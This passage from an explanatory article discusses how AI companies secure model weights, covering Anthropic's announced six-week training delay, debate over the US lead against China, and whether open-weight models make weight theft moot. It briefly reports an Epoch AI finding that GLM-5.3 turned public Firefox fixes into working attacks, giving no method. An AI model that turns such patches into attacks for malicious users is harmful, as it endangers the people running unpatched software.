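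Outsiders have little other evidence of how well companies protect their weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies do not state their security level publicly and that some researchers' laptops still held weights. The speaker expected companies to end that practice and keep weights only in data centres. Until they do, a thief can bypass a data centre's defences by stealing weights from one of these laptops, just as LLaMA's weights could leak through any approved researcher.

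The SL5 Task Force is working out how a company could build and run data centres that meet level 5, the standard for resisting attacks by the most capable states.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the company's security was not good enough for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company mainly wanted to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models (how reliably they act as their developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

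Amodei also wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up 23 per cent of a six-month lead. If only the lead matters and a theft would erase all of it, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of theft by more than 23 percentage points. For a 12-month lead, the threshold is about 12 points. In practice, a smaller reduction is enough, because better security also protects later models and the company is also using the time for alignment.

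A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post that quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has not said which security level it had in November or which one it wants to reach by January, so outsiders cannot check whether six weeks was enough.

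Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an international agreement. Weight security matters to this disagreement because a country that slows down by more than its lead falls behind, and a theft could end that lead suddenly.

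### Whether theft still matters when free models are close behind

Some observers think guarding the best models is becoming pointless. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap with the leading ones. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren took the warning to mean that the alliance no longer believed anyone could keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious users.

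Ordinary criminals would gain little from stealing a stronger model's weights. Free models read stolen files well, rarely refuse and cost little to run. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents for each hacking task it reliably solved, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 for the same tasks. To steal a stronger model, an extortionist would have to break into one of the best-defended companies in the world, and the model would be only slightly better at reading stolen files.

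Free models can also do serious damage without any theft. Fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser are public for a while before users receive them. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. People called that month "Black October" because so many critical software flaws were disclosed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

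But a small gap between the best closed models and free ones makes theft less important only if little happens during it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get equally good models for free. If a new model can find thousands of flaws and a free equivalent is six months away, defenders have six months to fix them. If a thief takes the weights on the first day and has them running in a month, defenders have only one month, and they may not know they have less time.
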